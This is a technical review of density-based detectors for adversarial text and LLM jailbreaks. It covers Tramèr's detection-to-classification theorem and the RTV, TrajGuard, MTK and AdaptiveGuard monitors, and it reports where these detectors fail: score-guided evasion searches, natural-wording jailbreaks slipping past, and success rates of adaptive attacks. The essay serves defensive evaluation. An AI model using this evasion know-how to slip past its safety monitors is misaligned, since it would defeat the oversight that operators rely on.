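Many attacks on images follow the gradient of a score, but half-space mass depth changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Colombo and colleagues say this protects LAROUSSE against gradient-based attacks, and even refer to security guarantees.

Others have made the same argument about image detectors, more carefully. Picot (2023), in *A Halfspace-Mass Depth-Based Method for Adversarial Attack Detection*, says the lack of a gradient makes the detector harder to attack directly. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* also describes the lack of a gradient as a difficulty for attackers.

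For text, the protection is probably small, because the usual word-replacement attacks search by querying the victim model, without using gradients. The attacks in STAKEOUT, Colombo and colleagues' benchmark, needed about 800 tries per text on average. An attacker who can see the detector's score or verdict could use it in the same kind of search.

The jumps in the score are also very small, because LAROUSSE averages over 10,000 cuts for each class. If a cut has 75% of the training texts on one side and 25% on the other, crossing it changes the average by 0.5/10,000, or 0.00005. A word replacement that moves the features across 400 such cuts in the same direction changes the score by 0.02. The score is therefore fine-grained enough to show which of two replacements looks less suspicious.

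If the attacker sees only whether the detector flagged an input, a smooth score is no easier to attack than a jagged one, because applying a threshold to either gives a yes-or-no output with no useful gradient. In this respect, RDE would be no easier to search against than LAROUSSE, even though RDE's density is a smooth function of the features.

The lack of a gradient could matter more for an attacker with full access, since some text attacks use gradients to select words. Evidence from images suggests that it slows such attackers without stopping them. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes an informed attack on a detector that simplifies images, for example by reducing the number of brightness levels. Some of these steps have no useful gradient, so the attack had to restart several times from random points, which made it slower and less reliable. Two versions that aimed for a particular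 wrong digit still succeeded in 44% and 24% of attempts on handwritten digits.

Those attacks could change any pixel by any amount. Neither version ever succeeded when the size of the change was kept within a commonly used limit. The detector may have offered real protection against this attack, but the test does not separate the effect of the missing gradient from that of the simplified images.

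Borji's attack also worked against a classifier that first compresses every image as a JPEG, another step without a useful gradient. It succeeded in 99% of attempts, though keeping the correct label is a fairly easy goal.

Colombo and colleagues report no test of LAROUSSE against an attacker who knows about the detector. All nine attacks in their benchmark target only the victim model, so their results do not support the claim about security.

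### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Experiments can only show that a detector resists the attacks that someone tried. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that if a detector resisted every attack of a certain size, anyone who had it could build a classifier that resists every attack of half that size. The classifier might be extremely slow, but it would need no further training data.

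The proof needs a measure of distance between inputs. For two texts of the same length, this can be the number of positions at which their words differ. Treat the victim model and its detector as one system that either rejects a text or gives it a label. The system is robust at distance e for a clean text x if

- it accepts x and labels it correctly, and
- for every text within distance e of x, it either rejects the text or gives it the same correct label as x.

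The new classifier handles an incoming text z in three steps:

1. Run the system on z. If it accepts z, output its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all texts within distance e/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that text.
3. If there is no such text, output a random label.

Now suppose the system is robust at distance e for a clean text x with correct label y, and an attacker has turned x into z with at most e/2 changes.

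If the system accepts z, its label must be y, because z is within distance e of x.

If the system rejects z, the search will find an accepted text, because x is within e/2 of z and the system accepts x. It may find a different accepted text, x′, instead of x. But x′ is at most e/2 from z, and z is at most e/2 from x, so x′ is at most e from x. Since the system is robust at that distance and accepts x′, it must give x′ the label y.

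The new classifier is therefore correct in both cases. If the system is robust at distance e for 90% of clean texts, the classifier is robust at distance e/2 for at least 90% of them. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

#### How long the search takes

Take a text of 20 words with 10 possible substitutes for each, and a detector that is robust to four changes. The classifier is then robust to two changes, and in the worst case it has to search every text within two changes of the one it received:

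| Words changed | Candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| 2 | 190 × 10² = 19,000 |
| Total | 19,201 |

There are 190 ways to choose two of the 20 positions. Zhu and colleagues measured BERT's speed on news items at about 275 a second. At that speed, running the victim model on all the candidates would take 70 seconds, which is far too slow for ordinary use but practical in an experiment.

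The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of changes. Allowing five changes in the same text gives about 1.6 billion candidates, which would take more than two months to search at that speed. Allowing 16 changes in a 160-word review gives more than 10³⁷ candidates. Tramèr calls the equivalent search for images intractable.

#### Conditions on the substitutes

The proof relies on two properties of distance. First, if z is within reach of x, then x must be within reach of z; otherwise, the search may never return to the original. Second, two small steps must add up to a distance that the detector's guarantee covers.

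Counting changed words satisfies both conditions if the vocabulary consists of fixed groups of interchangeable words. In a group of 11, for example, each word's substitutes are the other 10. Real synonym lists don't form such groups. "Fine" may be a substitute for "good", and "thin" for "fine" but not for "good". An attacker could change "good" to "fine", and the search could then change "fine" to "thin". The resulting text differs from the original in only one position, but a detector tested only on direct synonyms of "good" has no guarantee for it.

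TextFooler's lists of nearest words have this problem, and they also may not be reversible, because one word can be among another's 50 nearest neighbours without the reverse being true. BAE's substitutes also depend on the surrounding words, so the list for one position can change when the attacker replaces a word elsewhere.

Similarity thresholds also need care. TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and altered sentences, or an angle of at most 33 degrees between their vectors. Two steps of that size can add up to 66 degrees, a similarity of only 0.41. To get a classifier that is robust at TextFooler's threshold, the detector would therefore have to be robust down to a similarity of 0.41. With TF-adjusted's stricter threshold of 0.98, it would have to be robust down to 0.92.

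The correct label must not change within the distance the guarantee covers. If four replacements can turn a genuine positive review into a genuine negative one, no detector can be robust at that distance for both reviews. To be robust for the positive review, the system would have to reject the negative review or label it positive, but to be robust for the negative review, it would have to accept that review and label it negative.

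#### From a classifier back to a detector

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at distance e/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at distance e. The detector rejects any text that has a neighbour within e/2 that the classifier labels differently. If an altered text is misclassified but passes this check, the classifier must give the same wrong label to a text halfway between it and the original. This contradicts the classifier's robustness, because the halfway text is within e/2 of the original. If distance is the number of changed words, and words can only be swapped within fixed groups of substitutes, a halfway text always exists when e is even.

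The MLMD detector runs a limited version of the same check, replacing one word at a time. A full check would cover all the allowed replacements and their combinations.

#### What the result implies

Tramèr used the theorem to judge whether 14 published image detectors could be as good as their results suggested. A detector can wrongly flag a clean image or miss an adversarial one, and the classifier can be wrong even without an attack. Subtracting the sum of these three error rates from 100% gives a lower bound on the share of images for which the whole system is robust, provided that the test used the worst possible attacks.

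For Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, this bound was 81%. The best classifier available to Tramèr was robust for only 59% of images at half the distance. A detector that robust would imply a major advance in classification, which Lee and colleagues never claimed. Tramèr reached the same conclusion about 12 of the 14 detectors, and attributes their high reported robustness mainly to testing against fixed attacks. The gap between detector and classifier is much smaller for methods with a mathematical guarantee. In one comparison, a detector with guaranteed robustness was robust for 37% of images, and a classifier with the same kind of guarantee was robust for 39% at half the distance.

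The same calculation can be tried with RDE. Against TextFooler on IMDB, RDE wrongly flags 10% of clean reviews and misses 3.4% of adversarial ones. BERT's error rate on IMDB is about 8% in Colombo and colleagues' benchmark. If TextFooler were the worst possible attack, the system would be robust for at least 78% of reviews, and there would be a slow classifier with the same robustness to changes half as large. Yoo and colleagues do not claim this robustness, and their concession about full access implies that worse attacks than TextFooler are possible. Their 96.6% detection rate therefore doesn't measure protection against attacks in general.

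The theorem only links progress on detection to progress on classification. It does not show that robust detection is impossible, or that any particular detector is easy to evade. It is also not an argument against a detector whose owner expects only static attacks.

A robust detector would be more surprising if even slow methods can't make classifiers more robust. Tramèr doubts that they can, because evidence from images suggests that robustness is limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. With adversarial training, for example, classifiers can become robust on every CIFAR-10 training image but remain much less robust on new ones. That evidence may not apply to short texts, where a computer can check every allowed change within a small distance. Short texts also make claims of robustness easier to test. To test whether a detector is robust to four changes in a 20-word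 sentence, a researcher can build the slow classifier, let an attacker change two words, and count how often the classifier's label is correct.

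## Do density detectors work on prompts to large language models?

Density detectors catch many jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a language model answers a request it would normally refuse. Three detectors from 2026 did well against most attacks in their designers' tests, although one missed 42% of the prompts from an attack with natural wording. Unfamiliar but harmless prompts can cause many false alarms. In one test, adding a Mahalanobis detector to a safety filter made the filter flag 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili.

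### From wrong labels to forbidden answers

A language model writes open-ended text, so unlike a film-review classifier, it has no fixed classes to which a detector could fit Gaussians. The closest equivalent is the split between answering and refusing. The model normally refuses a plainly harmful request, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets it to answer the same request.

An attacker also has more freedom with a jailbreak than with an adversarial review, which must still read much like the original. A jailbreak can look nothing like the plain request, as long as the model gives the forbidden answer. Larger changes may shift the hidden features more, but the freedom to make them also gives the attacker many more prompts to try in search of one whose features look normal.

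Ordinary prompts vary more than film reviews do. They can be about anything, in any language, so no collection of clean prompts covers them all. A prompt in a sparse region of the feature space is often unusual rather than adversarial.

Detectors for large language models also use different vectors from detectors for BERT. BERT can summarise a text in a marker at the start because each token's vector depends on the whole text. In most large language models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so detectors usually use the vectors of the prompt's last tokens.

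### Three choices of reference data

Whoever builds the detector must decide which prompts count as normal, and in particular what to do with harmful requests that nobody has disguised.

If the reference data contain only benign prompts, the detector flags anything unlike them, including plainly harmful requests but also harmless prompts on unfamiliar subjects.

A detector can instead compare a prompt's distance to benign prompts with its distance to malicious ones. It flags prompts that are relatively close to the malicious group.

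A detector can also treat all ordinary prompts as normal, whether harmless or plainly harmful. It then flags only prompts that are far from both groups and leaves the model to refuse the plainly harmful ones.

An example shows how the choice changes the result. Suppose a model has two hidden features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group of prompts. Benign prompts centre on (0, 0) and plainly harmful ones on (6, 0). A jailbreak lands halfway between them, at (3, 0), and a harmless prompt in an unfamiliar language lands at (0, 5). The table gives squared distances, with thresholds that flag 5% of the prompts each detector treats as normal.

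| Prompt | Distance to benign group | Distance to benign minus distance to malicious | Distance to the nearer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful, (6, 0) | 36, flagged | 36, flagged | 0, passed |
| Jailbreak, (3, 0) | 9, flagged | 0, flagged | 9, flagged |
| Unfamiliar but harmless, (0, 5) | 25, flagged | −36, passed | 25, flagged |
| Threshold | 6.0 | −16.3 | 6.0 |

For a prompt at (x, y), the difference in the middle column is

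(x² + y²) − ((x − 6)² + y²) = 12x − 36.

The second feature cancels, just as the quadratic term cancels when Gaussians with a shared covariance produce a softmax layer. Such a detector is a linear classifier that separates benign from malicious prompts. An unfamiliar language does not affect its decision, but it would also miss a jailbreak at (0, 5). If each group has its own covariance, the feature cancels only partly.

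### Treating harmful prompts as normal: RTV

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, chose the option of treating all ordinary prompts as normal. Their detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), reads the hidden features of Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. It works as follows:

1. Run 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through the model. At layers 18, 25 and 32, take the difference between the mean features of the two groups. Earlier research had found that this direction largely controls whether a model refuses.
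2. For each prompt, compute the cosine similarity between this direction and the features of each of the last five tokens. Three layers and five tokens give 15 numbers.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the 15 numbers of the harmless prompts and another to those of the harmful ones.
4. Flag a new prompt if its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer group is above a threshold that 5% of the fitting prompts exceed.

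RTV thus reduces thousands of features to 15 before fitting anything. With 100 prompts per group, some of the estimated variances could still be much too small, so Derya and Sunar use a shrunken covariance. It mixes the measured covariance S with a round cloud of the same average variance m:

Σ = (1 − α) S + α m I,

where I is the identity matrix and the data determine α. If α is 0.1 and m is 1, a direction with a measured variance of 0.000001 gets a variance of about 0.1. A deviation of 0.01 in that direction would have added 100 to the squared distance, but now adds only 0.001. MCD protects the fit against outliers, whereas shrinkage protects it against having too few samples.

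Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 50 prompts from each of nine standard attacks, and on 164 prompts from an attack they had designed to evade JBShield, an earlier detector. JBShield checks the hidden features for two learned signals and needs 30 examples of each type of attack, while RTV's Gaussians need no attack examples.

| Attack | Caught by RTV | Caught by JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| SAA, DrAttack, Puzzler, Zulu, Base64 | 100% each | 97–100% |
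| IJP | 96% | 91% |
| GCG | 88% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 97% |
| PAIR | 58% | 77% |
| Attack designed to evade JBShield | 100% | about 0% |

At this threshold, RTV flagged 7 of 100 new harmless prompts and 3 of 100 new harmful ones. With a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 81% of the prompts designed to evade JBShield.

Derya and Sunar attribute the poor result for PAIR to the natural wording of its prompts, which gives them features close to those of harmless prompts. Density detectors for classifiers have the same weakness when an altered text has features typical of the wrong class.

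Because RTV uses the distance to the nearer group, it can also miss a jailbreak whose 15 numbers resemble those of a plainly harmful prompt. It passes such a prompt on the assumption that the model will refuse. A detector could instead check whether the model starts to answer and, if it does, measure the distance to the harmless group only. Derya and Sunar did not try this, which would be equivalent to using the predicted class in a text classifier.

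### Watching the answer as it forms: TrajGuard

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares benign with malicious prompts, but applies the comparison while the model writes its answer. It found that the features of jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those of benign prompts. As the model wrote a harmful answer, its features moved toward those of malicious prompts.

Liu and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, in eight layers of the victim model. After each new token, TrajGuard does the following:

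1. In each layer, average the features of the last three tokens and reduce them to 64 dimensions with PCA.
2. Subtract the Mahalanobis distance to the malicious group from the distance to the benign group.
3. Average the result over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. Call this average r.
4. Update the running score p to 0.8p + 0.2r.
5. If p stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and ask a language model to judge whether the partial answer is safe. Stop if it is unsafe. Otherwise, reset p to zero and continue.

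The judge is normally the victim model. Because of the smoothing in step 4, a sudden change in r takes about three tokens to have half its effect on p, so a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm.

The tests used 100 harmful requests, 12 attacks and four victim models. The last column shows TrajGuard's relative reduction in the success rate.

| Victim model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TrajGuard | Reduction |
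|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 2% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 4% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% | 87% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Liu and colleagues report an average defence rate of 95%. This is 100% minus the average attack success rate with the defence in place, so it includes attacks that would have failed anyway. With Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to filter unsafe prompts, attack success rates were 7% to 9%, so TrajGuard was better on three of the models and slightly worse on Mistral-7B.

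TrajGuard's low false positive rate depends on the judge. With Vicuna-7B, the full system raised the false positive rate by 1.0 percentage point on two collections of harmless prompts. Without the judge, the increase was 18.4 points. Running the judge every 40 tokens without the density detector also raised the rate by only 1.0 point, but delayed each answer by 750 milliseconds, compared with 190 for the full system. The density detector therefore saves time by determining when to run the judge. The comparison does not include attack success, so it does not show whether the detector also helps catch more attacks.

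For most attacks, TrajGuard intervened after 18 to 33 tokens, but for one it took about 86. By then, a service that displays the answer as the model generates it would already have shown part of the answer.

### Ranks instead of distances: Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector fitted only to benign prompts. At every layer, MTK records which reference prompts are near the prompt being checked.

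The reference bank has 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, MTK sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and takes the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. If the ten nearest prompts are all benign, the average rank is 5.5. If the 20 nearest are malicious and the next ten are benign, it is 25.5. A model with 32 layers gives a list of 32 average ranks.

An isolation forest then checks whether the list is unusual. It repeatedly splits a set of benign lists at a random value of a randomly chosen layer until each list is alone. A list in a sparse region usually needs fewer splits. MTK builds 500 such sets of splits and flags prompts that take few splits to isolate on average. Like other density detectors, it learns where clean data are common, though it doesn't use a Gaussian.

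The forest is trained only on benign lists, but MTK still needs the malicious prompts in the bank. Without them, the ten nearest benign prompts would always have ranks 1 to 10, and every list would be the same. MTK is therefore only partly a benign-only method. Its ranks also don't reflect how far away the neighbours are, so a harmless prompt far from the whole bank could look normal if the prompts nearest to it are benign.

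Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten attacks and four victim models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B). MTK needed no jailbreak examples, and its average AUC was between 92% and 95% for each model. It beat all seven rival detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. Its lowest AUC was 83.5%, for SAA on Vicuna-7B.

On Llama-3-8B, MTK had an AUC of 94.0% against PAIR and 96.1% against AutoDAN. On the same model, RTV's detection rates were lowest for these two attacks, at 58% and 72%, but detection rates are not comparable with AUCs.

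Zhang and colleagues give detection rates at several thresholds for GCG:

| False positive rate | GCG prompts caught by MTK |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 2.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 95% |

A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would get 50,000 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 5%. At 0.1%, it would get 1,000, but MTK would miss four out of five attacks.

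The results also depend on the size and source of the reference bank. The average AUC for three attacks on Llama-2-7B was 83.8% with 200 prompts of each kind, 93.8% with 800, and 90.6% with 1,600. It was 88.0% with a bank drawn from other collections.

### Which layers to read in a language model

In 12-layer text classifiers, the last few layers were the best for detecting word replacements. The best layers are less consistent across the three detectors for language models.

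Derya and Sunar chose layer 18 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers because the model's refusals depended most on layers 17 to 22. When they removed the refusal direction from those layers, the model gave its most harmful answers. They chose layer 32 because the trace of their new attack grew stronger there, and layer 25 because it lies between the other two. The table shows how well each layer worked for detecting that attack.

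| Layers | Caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| 25 | 68.9% | 94.6% |
| 32 | 95.1% | 98.7% |
| 18 and 32 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| 18, 25 and 32 | 100% | 99.5% |

Adding layer 25 to the other two caught only one more prompt out of 164. Layer 18 was much better than layer 25, so detection did not simply improve with depth. Derya and Sunar chose these layers after looking at jailbreak prompts, so RTV did use attack examples, although not to fit its Gaussians.

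TrajGuard openly uses jailbreaks to choose its layers, and these share no prompts or templates with the test set. For each layer, Liu and colleagues shift each jailbreak's features in random directions and measure how far the features must move to leave the malicious group's region. They keep the eight layers with the smallest median distance. Oddly, a layer gets the best possible score, a median distance of zero, if most jailbreaks are already outside that region. The rule also ignores benign prompts, so it does not directly select the layers that best separate them from jailbreaks.

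MTK avoids having to choose layers by using all of them. On two Llama models, the deeper half of the layers worked better than the shallower half, and all layers together worked best. This fits Darrin and colleagues' results for out-of-distribution text, so using every layer is a reasonable default for a defender who has no attack examples. RTV's layer numbers apply only to Llama-3-8B, the one model Derya and Sunar tested.

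### Reading a separate guard model

Many services put a guard model, a smaller language model trained to recognise unsafe text, in front of the main model. A density detector can use the guard's features instead of the main model's, so it doesn't need access to the main model.

Guard models often fail on unfamiliar attacks. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that the guard model LlamaGuard blocked 72% of plainly unsafe prompts but only 12% to 50% of those from three kinds of jailbreak. They trained a small GPT-2 model as a guard and fitted a Gaussian to its second-to-last-layer features for each class, safe and unsafe, with a shared covariance, as Lee and colleagues did for images. AdaptiveGuard treats a prompt as unfamiliar if it is far from both classes, and learns from the prompts it flags.

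AdaptiveGuard caught 95.5% of unknown jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%. If the test had equal numbers of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, the false positive rate was about 3%. But AdaptiveGuard's training included some jailbreak prompts so that it would learn to separate them from ordinary text. Its score also depends on which properties of a prompt are unusual for GPT-2, and these may not be the properties that make the victim model answer.

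#### The benchmark result for Mahalanobis distance

Derya and Sunar write that Mahalanobis distance was the strongest method overall in MAAD, a benchmark of seven kinds of failure in language models. The team behind MAAD, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, now presents a benchmark of seven kinds of failure called MOOD in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). Its main results support a narrower claim, because they show how much Mahalanobis distance adds to a guard model and never use it alone.

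Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on data that excluded all seven failures, which include jailbreaks, extreme flattery and deception about using software tools. They fitted one Gaussian to the activations of the guard's last hidden layer on safe conversations, then added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian to the guard's score. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The guard in the table is based on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

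| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught | Average over seven failures | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 46.3% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 61.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both | 70.0% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

Mahalanobis distance was the most useful single addition by a small margin, and it helped more with jailbreaks than with most other failures. For insecure code, it raised detection only from 0.0% to 1.8%.

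The features of familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Mahalanobis distance helped most with failures far from this line, and less with those along it, such as flattery. As in the two-feature example, a detector that only compares safe with unsafe cannot measure how far an input lies from the line.

A more flexible density may not do much better. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied anomalies in models trained to behave differently under certain conditions. Its *MAD research update 2* reports that a neural network that can learn densities of almost any shape performed nearly the same as plain Mahalanobis distance on the features of Llama 3.1. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that no detector worked across all their models and tasks. These experiments did not test jailbreaks, but they suggest that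 the shape of the density is not the main obstacle to detection.

### Unfamiliar but harmless prompts

The Swahili conversations in the benchmark are translations of harmless ones that the monitor normally accepts, so language is the only important difference. Perplexity improved detection almost as much as Mahalanobis distance did and caused far fewer false alarms on Swahili, so it is the better choice for a service with users in many languages.

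Feng and colleagues also reduced false alarms on Swahili to 7.6% by adding only 20 harmless Swahili examples to the data used to fit the Gaussian. Average detection stayed at 44.8%.

A few examples can substantially change a Gaussian fitted to a large collection if the collection varies very little in the direction where those examples differ. Suppose there are 40,000 conversations, with a variance of 0.0001 in a direction where Swahili differs from the mean by 1. This difference adds 1/0.0001 = 10,000 to the squared distance. Including twenty Swahili examples in the fit raises the variance by about 20/40,000 = 0.0005, to 0.0006, and the contribution falls to 1/0.0006, or about 1,700.

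The same sensitivity means that if someone mistook 20 similar jailbreaks for harmless prompts and added them to the data, the detector would become much worse at detecting that attack. MCD would protect against this by treating the jailbreaks as outliers, but it would probably also discard the 20 Swahili examples, so a defender using a robust fit might have to give a new language its own Gaussian.

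Detectors can also wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as Zhang and colleagues' example, "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" With thresholds that flagged about 5% of ordinary prompts, most of the detectors compared with MTK flagged a larger share of these alarming-sounding prompts, in one case 55%. MTK flagged 2% of them and caught 95% of GCG jailbreaks.

But the test prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and so did 200 of the benign prompts in MTK's bank. Zhang and colleagues gave the other detectors OR-Bench prompts too. This usually reduced their false alarms, but they also caught fewer jailbreaks, so MTK's advantage doesn't come only from its data. It is unclear how MTK would do on alarming words from a different source.

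TrajGuard's density detector also reacts to sensitive subjects. With Vicuna-7B, it called the judge 0.06 times per prompt on general instructions and 0.47 times on safe questions about sensitive topics. Liu and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. They set the threshold from scores collected during the answers, and many scores in an answer of up to 128 tokens could cross it, which may be why even general instructions exceeded the target. They expect that specialised fields such as medicine and law may need their own reference data.

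Derya and Sunar fitted and tested RTV on prompts from the same two collections, so its false positive rate of about 5% may not hold for prompts in other languages or on other subjects.

### Who can use these detectors

RTV, TrajGuard and MTK all need access to the victim model's hidden features. Liu and colleagues say this restricts TrajGuard to open-weight models, but the owner of a closed model could use it too. The owner's customers, who lack that access, could use a separate guard model such as AdaptiveGuard.

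Open weights make detectors easier to install but also easier to avoid. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the detector, so the detector only protects a service that someone other than the attacker runs. An attacker can also study the same weights before attacking that service.

Most of the victim models in these tests have seven or eight billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3-32B, and TrajGuard again reduced the average attack success rate to 5%. In the MOOD benchmark, monitors that combined a guard with a density detector improved as the guard grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These results are encouraging, but they may not hold for much larger models.

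### Attackers who know about the detector

Published attacks have defeated monitors that read a language model's hidden features, including out-of-distribution detectors. The evaluations of RTV and MTK therefore include attackers with full access to the model and the detector.

The strongest attack on RTV obtained a forbidden answer without detection for 7 of 100 prompts. With only 100 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. An attack tailored to JBShield had succeeded 53.4% of the time, using about a thirteenth of the computation. Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between avoiding detection and getting an answer, because the numbers that must look normal are closely tied to whether the model refuses. They leave testing against attackers with deeper access to the model's inputs for future work.

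MTK caught an average of 85% of informed attacks on Llama-2-7B across 27 versions of the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at most 19% of attempts in any version both evaded MTK and obtained a forbidden answer. For four earlier detectors, the corresponding averages were 60% on Llama-2-7B and 88% on Vicuna-7B.

The 19% is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues multiplied the attack's success rate by the share of attempts that MTK missed, which is correct only if success and evasion are independent. In one version, 38% of attempts succeeded and MTK missed 48%, which gives an estimate of 18%. If MTK missed every successful attempt, the true figure would be 38%. Counting the attempts that both succeeded and evaded MTK would give the actual rate.

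Liu and colleagues did not test TrajGuard against an informed attacker, and they acknowledge that an attacker with full access might evade it. For RTV and MTK, the team that built each detector also designed the attacks on it, so someone else's attacks could succeed more often.
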